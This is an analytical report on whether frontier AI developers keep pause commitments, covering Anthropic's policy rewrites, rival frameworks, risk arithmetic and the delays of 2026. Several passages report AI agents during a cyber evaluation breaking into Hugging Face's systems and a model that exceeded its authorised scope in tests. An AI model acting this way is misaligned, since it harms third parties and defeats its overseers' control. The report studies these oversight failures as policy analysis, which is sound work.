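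Evaluators should also have the authority to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, as *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* proposes. This would remove the company's conflict of interest but not the scientific uncertainty. METR staff disagreed about some of the evidence on acceleration, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. A law would therefore have to specify what happens when the evidence is unclear. Preferably, the safeguards would apply until the developer shows they are unnecessary. OpenAI's proposal for federal legislation leaves the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors largely undefined, as the Institute for Security and Technology points out.

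Evaluators also have to work quickly. On 5 November, METR published its view that Anthropic's models as of mid-July, 113 days earlier, had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the old rate, they advanced as much in those 113 days as they once did in about seven months. Evaluators who work inside the company all year could reach a conclusion much sooner, provided they see new models as soon as the company's own researchers do.

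## Should a developer stop while its rivals continue?

Even if evaluators recognise a dangerous capability in time, the developer still has to decide whether to stop, and its rivals may be only a few months behind. In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop in that situation. It now promises to do so only if its competitors are well behind or have strong safety measures.

### How the pause rule changed

In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay new models whenever its ability to scale outstripped its ability to follow the required safety procedures. "Scaling" included better algorithms as well as more computing power, so the company could not have avoided a pause by improving its methods on the same chips.

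In a footnote to its policy, Anthropic said it would measure a model's danger against a world without other advanced AI systems, because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". It could relax its safeguards if society's defences improved, but not because another company's model was equally dangerous.

The policy had one exception, which GovAI quotes, for an "extreme emergency". Its example was a situation in which a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to stop it. An ordinary competitor with weaker filters would not have qualified.

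Version 2, from October 2024, had a much wider escape clause, which Zvi reproduces. It let Anthropic lower its own safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The rationale was that Anthropic would then add little to the danger. If it used the clause, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

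The rule otherwise stayed fairly strict. In version 2.2, Anthropic still said it would restrict deployment and further scaling if it could not show its safeguards were adequate. If a model was only just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could also slow development before Anthropic had to stop, by limiting further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until the safeguards were ready.

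Version 3.0 removed the general pause rule in February 2026. Anthropic now promises to delay only in certain situations that depend on its competitors. According to GovAI, Anthropic started with strong safeguards under version 2 and could weaken them if rivals did not match them, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and promises stronger ones if rivals adopt them or if it has a clear lead. Zvi adds that Anthropic is now willing to reach a dangerous threshold first, while the old clause applied only if a rival had passed it or was about to.

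### What Anthropic still promises

The remaining commitments are in Appendix A of version 3.4, where Anthropic describes three scenarios.

| Scenario | What Anthropic would have to know | What it promises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or will imminently have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
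| Competitors have strong safety measures | There is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | To delay as needed until it matches or exceeds those competitors' overall reduction in risk |
| General upleveling | There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

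A "highly capable" model is one that crosses the automated-research threshold. The ability to help design new biological weapons would therefore not by itself trigger either promise to delay, however far ahead Anthropic was.

If Anthropic is in the lead, it can pause without giving up much, but only for as long as it stays ahead. Suppose it is eight months ahead of its nearest rival and considers a lead of less than three months insignificant. If the rival keeps moving at the same pace, Anthropic has promised at most five months of delay.

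The promise to match careful competitors is harder to trigger, because one careless or secretive company is enough to prevent it from applying. If Anthropic has five relevant competitors and an independent 80 per cent chance of getting strong evidence about each, its chance of getting it about all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent.

General upleveling applies to ordinary models as well as highly capable ones, but it never requires a pause. GovAI values it because it could lead companies to copy one another's best safeguards.

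Anthropic judges which scenario applies, and no outsider has the power to declare that one has arisen. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information it needs and have to use its best judgement, because competitors keep their unreleased models secret.

The appendix doesn't cover what may be the most likely situation, in which several developers are close together and at least one cannot show that its model is safe. Anthropic makes no promise to delay in that case. It added in April 2026 that it might still pause in situations the appendix doesn't cover, and version 3.4 says the company would "strongly consider" doing so. Anthropic could therefore consider a pause, decide against it and still comply with the policy.

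### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind treat careless rivals

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has an escape clause similar to the one in Anthropic's version 2. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements for that capability. It must first conclude that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

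The requirement to stay more protective than rivals could prevent companies from repeatedly weakening their safeguards in response to each other. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 95 per cent of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 60 per cent. OpenAI might drop to 70 per cent, but if the rival had the same rule, it could not cite OpenAI's decision as a reason to go below 60. The rule works only if each company knows how good the other's filters are.

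Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 resembles Anthropic's version 3.0, which came a year later. It treats some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do much less for society if other developers don't adopt them. Google DeepMind's own adoption may depend on whether others do. Anthropic's 2026 change therefore brought its policy closer to its rivals' policies, although neither rival had made an equally prominent promise to pause.

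### Anthropic's collective-action argument and Karnofsky's defence

Anthropic argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen", but it changed the rule in advance because it thought it likely enough to prepare for.

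In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic explains why it no longer expected other developers or governments to join it. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade them to act, but it found itself in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

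The federal government had also turned towards competitiveness and growth. The safeguards for later thresholds looked extremely difficult for one company to achieve. Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that SL5, the highest of RAND's five security levels, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined its future safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

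Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues that the old rule also distorted Anthropic's judgement. If staff concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company might have had to stop for years, so they were under great pressure to conclude that it had not. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he says he felt the pressure.

This is probably his best argument. But the pressure comes from letting the company judge its own model, and an independent evaluator would reduce that pressure while keeping the consequence.

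Karnofsky also thinks that companies know too little about the future to bind themselves wisely. He can imagine circumstances in which a unilateral pause would be right but is not confident that anyone could define them in advance. That uncertainty is a good reason to avoid detailed promises about distant models, but a weaker reason to drop a general promise not to proceed without adequate safeguards, because the general promise didn't depend on predicting which safeguards would work.

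According to Zvi, Chris Painter of METR also worried that without a fixed line, the danger might rise gradually, with no single moment that alarmed people.

### When stopping would make things worse

A calculation with invented figures can test Anthropic's argument. Suppose developer A adds a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe and developer B independently adds 4 per cent. The total risk is 1 − (0.98 × 0.96), or 5.92 per cent. If A stops and its risk disappears, the total falls to 4 per cent. Stopping therefore increases the total risk only if it raises B's risk above 5.92 per cent, an increase of almost half.

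How much B's risk has to rise depends on how dangerous A is:

break-even rise in B's risk = A's risk × (1 − B's risk)

If A adds only 0.5 per cent to the risk, a rise in B's risk from 4 to about 4.5 per cent cancels the benefit of stopping. If A adds 10 per cent, B's risk has to rise from 4 to 13.6 per cent to cancel it. Anthropic's argument is therefore strongest for a developer whose models are already fairly safe. It is weakest for a developer that has a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, which is when a conditional pause rule applies.

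The argument against stopping gets stronger with more rivals. If A competes with four developers that each add a 4 per cent risk, and all of them become less careful when A stops, each one's risk only has to rise to about 4.5 per cent to cancel the benefit of A stopping.

Suppose instead that A pauses only long enough to cut its own risk from 2 to 0.5 per cent and then resumes. The pause is worthwhile unless it raises B's risk above about 5.45 per cent. This test is slightly harder to meet than the one for a permanent stop, but A should also lose much less of its research, influence and market position.

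### What could raise a rival's risk

Rivals might lose the benefit of A's safety research if A stops. Anthropic reports that some companies have adopted filters against biological weapons similar to its own, which is some evidence that safety methods spread. However, a company that stops training stronger models can keep studying the ones it has, so it would lose only the research that needs stronger models. Amodei considers that research important. In the two-developer example, this effect alone would justify continuing only if A's further research kept B's risk about a third lower, at 4 per cent instead of 5.92. The adoption of one kind of filter is not evidence of an effect that large.

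A developer that stops might also lose influence over rivals and governments. Anthropic kept developing AI, and its policy helped to spread company frameworks and shape early laws, but Anthropic reports that safety made little progress at the federal level in those years.

A pause might increase a company's influence. GovAI thinks it would have been a credible signal that the danger was serious, and could have prompted efforts to solve the collective-action problem. But Karnofsky thinks that in the political climate of early 2026 it would have made Anthropic look alarmist and helped its rivals raise money and recruit. He also thinks a company that is winning a race is better placed to propose a truce. Both views are predictions about politics, made without any example of a long pause by a leading developer.

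Finally, rivals might speed up as A's customers, investors and researchers moved to them. Karnofsky believes some companies close to the frontier would see a pause as an opportunity. ChinaTalk, however, estimates that Chinese developers would fall much further behind if they could not follow American ones, which suggests that followers slow down when leaders do. That estimate concerns the whole American frontier, so it may be weak evidence about a pause by one company while others continue.

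B's faster progress can add risk by leaving less time for safety work and public preparation. If B builds a dangerous model three months sooner, the added risk depends on how much of both those three months would have allowed.

All three effects are plausible, but the evidence is far too weak to show that a lone pause would raise a rival's risk by half. Anthropic's argument is a good reason not to promise an indefinite pause in every circumstance, but it doesn't establish that the company should continue with a model it considers dangerous.

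### How marginal risk can justify everyone at once

A developer can also argue that its own model adds little risk because similar models are already available. This marginal-risk argument doesn't depend on how rivals would react to a pause. It is most persuasive for misuse, because an attacker who is denied one model can use another.

Suppose five companies offer models that could help terrorists make the same pathogen. The chance of a successful attack is 10 per cent with all five models available, 9.8 per cent with four, and 2 per cent with none. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its model alone would reduce the risk by only 0.2 percentage points. Those five reductions add up to 1 point, but withdrawing all the models together would reduce the risk by 8 points. If every company keeps its model available for this reason, the risk remains five times as high as it would be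 if they all withdrew.

Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that its risks are relatively lower given the risks that other AI systems "unavoidably" pose. Those risks are unavoidable only for a company acting alone, since a rule that applied to all developers could prevent them.

The marginal-risk argument is much weaker when a developer might lose control of its own model, because B's model does nothing to stop A's from escaping. In the two-developer example, A's 2 per cent risk adds 1.92 percentage points to the total, almost as much as it would if B did not exist. A regulator that accepted marginal-risk arguments should therefore limit them mainly to misuse.

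Anthropic's policy sets conditions on such arguments. If the industry's overall risk is high and Anthropic justifies continuing partly on the basis of marginal risk, it must compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, describe the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to encourage regulation. These disclosures would at least show the public when several companies were using each other as an excuse. But the policy doesn't specifically require Anthropic to estimate how rivals would respond if it stopped, even though its collective-action argument depends on that estimate.

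### The dispute over broken promises

Much of the anger about version 3.0 concerned people who had relied on the earlier text. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. According to Zvi, some employees said they were ready to pause if Anthropic couldn't protect itself against state-backed hackers. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, told a critic that the policy's conditions for pausing were "very clear" and that the critic evidently had not read it. After the rewrite, Hubinger said he had only been defending the clarity of the text, not claiming that it would never change.

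Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, accused Anthropic and its staff of using the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people concerned about safety, and argue for voluntary rules at a time when governments were more willing to regulate. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded that the original text and many employees had made the commitments seem more ironclad than they were, which he called poor judgement. But he said the commitments were meant to make regulation more likely by showing that such rules could work.

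The critics have the better case on this point. Anthropic reserved the right to change its policy, and the escape clause was public. But the promise to pause was in bold near the front, and the first version's exception was far too narrow to cover ordinary competition, so readers could reasonably take the promise seriously.

Even so, neither Habryka nor Zvi thinks Anthropic should have kept the rule just because it had promised to. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but should never have published it. He wants the company to stop scaling and campaign for a pause, but not because of the policy. Zvi would rather Anthropic change the rule openly than break it silently later. He expects Anthropic to use its rivals as an excuse for almost anything, and has promised to admit he was wrong if it makes a significant sacrifice to pause for an extended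 period.

GovAI's reviewers, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, were rather negative at first but became more positive. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the rule and pause, which might put it behind less careful developers. It could keep the rule and use the escape clause, which would give it a reason to claim that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the rule openly and offer more transparency through Risk Reports and the Roadmap. They prefer the last option, partly because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause.

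Their list does not include a limited pause. Anthropic could have promised to stop for, say, three months after crossing a threshold without adequate safeguards, and to publish its reasons before resuming. This would have kept some of the value of a public alarm without requiring the company to fall behind indefinitely. GovAI does suggest other unconditional promises, such as to spend a minimum amount on the Roadmap's safety goals or to get board approval before releasing very capable models.

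The reviewers also worry that other companies will cite the change to weaken their own policies without becoming more transparent. They argue that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for regulation. Amodei's later proposals for federal law partly answer that criticism.

Breaking the promise also makes it harder for Anthropic to persuade its rivals to stop with it. A company that offers to stop if its rivals stop needs them to believe it. Since February 2026 they have had more reason to doubt such an offer from Anthropic, even if they agree that the old rule was a mistake.

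### What would make a pause rule credible

Under Appendix A, Anthropic needs evidence about its competitors that it usually can't get. Evaluators with access to several companies could provide that evidence. They could report whether each developer had a highly capable model and an adequate safety argument without revealing anyone's methods. Rivals could then check Anthropic's claims in the same way.

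The companies would also need to stop at the same threshold. Suppose company A reaches it in January and company B is four months behind. If A stops alone, B catches up in May and keeps going, so A's disadvantage grows for as long as it waits. If both must stop at the threshold, B stops in May too, and A loses its four-month lead but does not fall behind. A common threshold therefore limits the leader's loss to the lead it had. The companies would need to agree on how to measure the threshold, since a company using its own definition could always claim that it had not reached it yet.

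Companies could still withdraw from a common threshold if the agreement were voluntary. Anthropic went from a pause rule with one emergency exception to no general pause rule in 29 months, and its board approved the change. Current state laws would not prevent such a change, because they let a developer rewrite its framework and explain afterwards. A pause rule needs a statute that developers cannot amend and a regulator that can order them to stop. The statute should also let a pause end only when the safeguards are adequate. Under Appendix A, Anthropic's promise to delay can end because a competitor has caught up, even if its own model is no safer.

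## Have companies adopted and kept their commitments?

Until a statute can order developers to stop, stopping depends on whether they write safety policies and follow them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12 companies had published such a policy as of December 2025. Of the 20 companies that had promised to publish one under the Seoul commitments, 8 had not.

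### How many companies have a policy

Sixteen companies signed the commitments in May 2024 and four joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The number of signatories is therefore given as either 16 or 20, depending on whether the count includes the later four.

Six or eight signatories failed to publish a safety framework, depending on whether IBM and Samsung are counted. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six without one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. It treats IBM and Samsung separately. IBM had summarised how it already governs AI but had no framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. Counting both seems fairer, at least for IBM, because signatories had agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable.

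The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counted at least 12 companies with frameworks in November 2025, more than double the number a year earlier. The count covered all companies, but it matches the total for signatories alone because all 12 had signed the summit commitments. The summit may have prompted them to write frameworks, or companies that already planned to write one may have been more willing to sign.

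Counting documents would give a much larger number. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy alone. OpenAI has two documents in force, its Preparedness Framework and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties and depends on compute thresholds set by law.

The number of frontier developers without a policy depends on which companies count as frontier developers. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, graded nine leading companies in July 2026. At least three of them (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral) were not among the 12 companies that had a policy in December 2025. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a framework, so a new policy from one of them is no longer good evidence of voluntary restraint.

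### Chinese developers

MiniMax, Zhipu AI and 01.AI were the only Chinese companies to sign the Seoul commitments, and none had published a policy by December 2025. Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek never signed, so a count of broken Seoul commitments would not include them.

They have made other promises. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including those three and Baidu, signed safety commitments organised by a state-backed industry alliance. They pledged to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. Five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025, which also calls for better assessment of misuse in "frontier fields". Zhang and colleagues don't quote a capability threshold from either version, or any term that would oblige a company to stop.

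In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a framework much closer to a responsible scaling policy. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that mark unacceptable risk from cyber attacks, biological weapons or loss of control. Crossing a red line can lead to limits on further development or release. But the laboratory is a non-profit and wrote it as a model for others, so the framework doesn't show that any Chinese company has accepted such limits.

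Chinese companies also publish little about their tests. Concordia AI found that only 3 of 13 developers had released results from risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive hacking without publishing what it found.

China's rules from August 2023 require providers of public-facing generative AI that could influence public opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release, a check that the American state laws lack. The assessment covers areas such as socialist values, discrimination and reliability. Zhang and colleagues write that Chinese rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes. They recommend adding tests for catastrophic risk and making safety policies compulsory. If regulators take up the proposal, the lack of company policies may matter less in China than it would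 in the US, because the tests could be added to the existing pre-release review.

### What the scores measure

A company can publish a policy that commits it to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the non-profit SaferAI, scored the 12 published policies against 65 weighted criteria covering how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs its own decisions. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent.

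These percentages are very low partly because of the standard SaferAI used. It took its criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. Simeon Campos, who had argued that company policies skip the basic steps of risk management, co-wrote both the study and the framework its criteria follow. A company that chooses capability thresholds over a numerical risk tolerance because it thinks they are more workable will lose points.

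Comparing companies with each other avoids most of this difficulty. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where the best practices would earn 75 per cent and the median company gets 20. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Such governance practices are fairly ordinary and need no scientific breakthrough, so it is hard to excuse their absence by the novelty of AI.

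SaferAI scored companies' written policies and says that their practice may differ. Its score for Anthropic also predates the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, which removed the company's general promise to pause.

In Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), expert reviewers grade companies on their documents and on matters such as governance and how much information they share. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the leading scores as 2.66 for Anthropic (C+), 2.28 for OpenAI (C) and 2.01 for Google DeepMind (C), on a scale where 4.0 is an A. Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI failed.

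The best grade for safety frameworks was a B−. In what the Future of Life Institute calls existential safety, no company got more than a D+, and six of the nine failed. The companies therefore look considerably better at describing their procedures than at preparing for the worst outcomes. The institute isn't a neutral observer, since its chair, Max Tegmark, says AI companies are "sprinting toward a cliff", but it left the grading to a panel of experts.

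According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the panel also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause near dangerous thresholds, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts". SaferAI had also found that some commitments appeared to have weakened over time without clear justification.

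Neither study can show whether a company would stop when stopping is expensive. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the four companies the panel criticised, delayed important work several times in 2026, which is better evidence.

### The Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's August delays

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be completing a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the unreleased model the agents ran on because it had underestimated what the model could do (The Next Web, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

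OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* did not require the company to do more, because it requires safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level. OpenAI first placed a model at that level in September, and that model, Astra, had no part in the attack. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes that the safeguards its public products had in July would have prevented the incident, but its policy didn't require them for a model it was still testing.

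Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon let them execute code again in a restricted way, then reviewed the other work case by case.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. When it announced the pause on 18 August, it said its largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller runs and tests continued. The large run restarted on 28 August, but OpenAI did not say when that hold began, so its full length is unclear.

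In a separate delay, OpenAI announced on 7 August that it was pausing work on Astra that fell short of its new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards.

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards once a model "reaches" the Critical level. OpenAI applied this rule to Astra about three and a half weeks before it concluded, on 1 September, that the model had reached that level. Still, OpenAI would probably not have singled out Astra in this way without a written Critical category, and it had to explain publicly what it would do about a model that might belong in that category.

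By September, OpenAI considered the safeguards good enough and released Astra. It was still holding back some smaller experimental training runs on 1 September.

### OpenAI's September pause and the withheld model

OpenAI paused again after a configuration error gave a research model limited internet access. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* dates the discovery to 20 September. OpenAI halted reinforcement learning and its internal use of its frontier models, and resumed both 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

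During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research systems, and they found several weaknesses that it had to repair. The pause also led to a lasting change in how OpenAI trains its models. The company restarted training using stored copies of web pages instead of live internet access.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the public heard about the restart only on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had described weaknesses that an earlier review found in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

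OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that the company had shelved a public release planned for October because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model held back because the company needed more time to meet its safety standards.

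OpenAI did not say which standard the model had missed. Its written rules may have required the delay, because OpenAI says a model with Astra's hacking abilities needs safeguards against its own unauthorised actions before release. If GPT-6.1 Astra had those abilities and kept exceeding its instructions, OpenAI could hardly have claimed the risk was low enough. But OpenAI's explanation is equally consistent with an ordinary management decision.

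### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic's longest delay of 2026 was to its Mythos model. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead by doing so. In his November essay, Amodei describes such sacrifices as choices aligned with the company's mission.

In the best-known delay, Anthropic moved pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, says no particular incident or concern led to the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security and alignment by January.

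Mathur reports that during the delay Anthropic has been moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, including some senior technical leaders, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It has also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. The delay is therefore unlikely to be only a publicity exercise, though much of this work would also protect Anthropic's trade secrets.

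In a stock-market filing on 26 October, Anthropic disclosed that it was delaying pre-training by more than a month. It continued to release models, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but was holding back the general release of some newer models until it had better filters against misuse.

Anthropic decided to delay the training run at least 15 days before it announced, on 10 November, that it had reached its threshold for automated research. The announcement cannot have caused the delay, although the company may have expected to reach the threshold. This is one of Anthropic's most important thresholds, but reaching it did not require the company to stop anything, because its policy no longer contains a general rule requiring a stop.

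Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones is different because it applies repeatedly. By the same calculation as for the proposed 60-day wait, each wait delays progress by about 2.3 days if the new model would make researchers 20 per cent faster, and by seven days if it would double their speed. Anthropic has not set an end date for the experiment, and it decides which research counts as safety work and is exempt.

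### How many delays followed from a written rule?

The table classifies each delay by its main cause. "Written rule" means a published policy required the company to stop or delay the work. "Incident" means the company was responding to something that had gone wrong. "Discretion" covers decisions for which the company cited neither.

| Delay in 2026 | What stopped | What continued | Has it ended? | Main cause |
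| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, two weeks after the July incident | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | Research that met new controls | Yes | Incident |
| OpenAI, until 28 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller runs and tests | Yes | Incident |
| OpenAI, from 7 August | Astra work below the new security standard | Astra work that met it | Largely; Astra came out in September | Written rule, applied early |
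| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Security tests by AI agents | Yes | Incident |
| OpenAI, from October | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Access to the original Astra | Not by 18 November | Discretion, possibly a written rule |
| Anthropic, February to June | Release of Mythos | Access to earlier models | Yes | Discretion |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pre-training of the next frontier model | Model releases and safety work | No | Discretion |
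| Anthropic, 14 days for each new frontier model | Use of the model to improve later ones | Safety research | No, a standing experiment | Discretion |
| Anthropic, reported on 30 November | General release of some new models | Access to models already released | Not by 30 November | Discretion |

Only one of the nine delays clearly rests on a written threshold. Even that case is hard to interpret, because OpenAI discovered Astra's abilities within weeks of the Hugging Face attack and gave both events as reasons for its August slowdown. OpenAI had just lost control of one model, so it might well have been cautious with a stronger one whatever its policy required.

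Some of the other classifications are debatable. The hold on OpenAI's largest run was partly a response to Astra, since the run was for a future version of that model. Outside pressure may also have influenced decisions that the table lists as discretionary. By November, California was suing OpenAI, several politicians wanted a slowdown, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Companies rarely admit to acting under pressure, so their explanations probably understate its influence.

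Nevertheless, the results give little reason to think that thresholds can force a stop. The model that attacked Hugging Face had not reached the level at which OpenAI's policy required safeguards during development. Anthropic reached its research threshold, but its policy did not require a stop. Most of the delays came from an incident or from a decision that management could have made without any policy.

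Thresholds may have helped indirectly, because they gave staff a reason to test for dangerous hacking abilities and a category in which to report the result. A company that had never defined a Critical threshold might have noticed Astra's abilities later, or treated them mainly as a selling point. The table does not show this benefit because it lists only delays, not the discussions that led to them.

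### Do companies really stop at a cost?

OpenAI and Anthropic did give up things they valued. OpenAI's August and September pauses in reinforcement learning add up to about 25 days, though they did not cover exactly the same work. That is a large loss in one summer for a company whose rivals may be only a few months behind. OpenAI says the stronger security requirements brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its safety lead, Mia Glaese, said in August that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal".

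If rivals continued at the same speed, Anthropic's six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead, and the four months it held back Mythos would use up all of it. These delays count against the claim that competition makes any unilateral restraint impossible.

The costs are uncertain, though. A delay to pre-training need not delay a product by the same amount, because the company can prepare data or improve later stages of training while it waits. Investors' reaction is also weak evidence of what the delay will cost. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of Amodei's essay, but Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day, and the company had already disclosed the delay in October.

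The sceptical reading is that companies decide for themselves when to stop and for how long. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment work is good enough for training to begin. OpenAI's leadership can reject the advice of its internal safety group, although a board committee oversees the decision. In July, the month of the attack, OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for its Preparedness Framework. The Next Web says the company described this as streamlining.

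The blogger thezvi describes Anthropic more fairly than either its critics or Amodei. He thinks the company sometimes does the right thing at a real short-term sacrifice, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is left with no choice by circumstances. This seems true of OpenAI too. Both companies have shown that they can delay valuable work, but neither has yet continued a long delay against its own judgement because a written rule required it. Such a delay would be the clearest test of whether a threshold binds.

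The two readings are compatible, because a company may sincerely make sacrifices for safety and still keep full control over how large they become. The delays of 2026 are an encouraging sign of whether a company's character can be trusted, but they are much less useful for predicting what it will do next year, when the delay might have to last six months and a rival might be about to overtake it.

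### The rules that OpenAI wrote afterwards

OpenAI responded to the incidents by writing stricter rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its whole Preparedness Framework. During the September pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that companies should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still developing the framework for such documentation and described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It restarted training three days later.

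One of the new rules makes pausing the default. If OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Nobody has to predict a catastrophe or persuade the chief executive, and a mistaken pause does fairly little harm because it affects only one activity. This is a better design than a threshold that only requires a meeting, though outsiders can't see how often the teams follow the rule.

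By November, OpenAI also required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal deployment, or from there to public release. This would have closed part of the gap that the July incident exposed, because OpenAI now treats internal use as a stage with its own risks. But OpenAI says only that its internal safety group "may" review the conclusions. To show that the new reviews are binding, a company could publish each decision, including when a model fails, before it allows work to resume.

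## The same model under each tool

Suppose a large Californian developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and starts using it on the company's own code. On 1 March, staff discover that it can find unknown flaws in well-defended systems and break in without human help. The company plans to release the model on 1 May. A Chinese rival is six months behind, so it should reach the same ability around 1 September. That gap is realistic, since WPXI reports Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

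The table applies one version of each tool to this case. The company policy is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and the laws are California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. The compute rules are the existing FLOP thresholds and US chip export controls. No common rule on the pace of development is in force, so the last column uses the federal law Amodei has proposed.

| | Company policy | Laws in force | Compute rules | Proposed common rule |
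| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What triggers it, and when? | The discovery on 1 March, if the model may be at the Critical level | The size of the training run brings duties into force before 1 March; reports follow within three months and at release | Chip sales and the size of the training run, months before the discovery | The risk assessment before internal use, or a later government test |
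| Who decides? | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group | The developer, then California's Attorney General or the European Commission | The developer estimates its FLOP; the US Commerce Department rules on chip exports | A government agency, with licensed testers |
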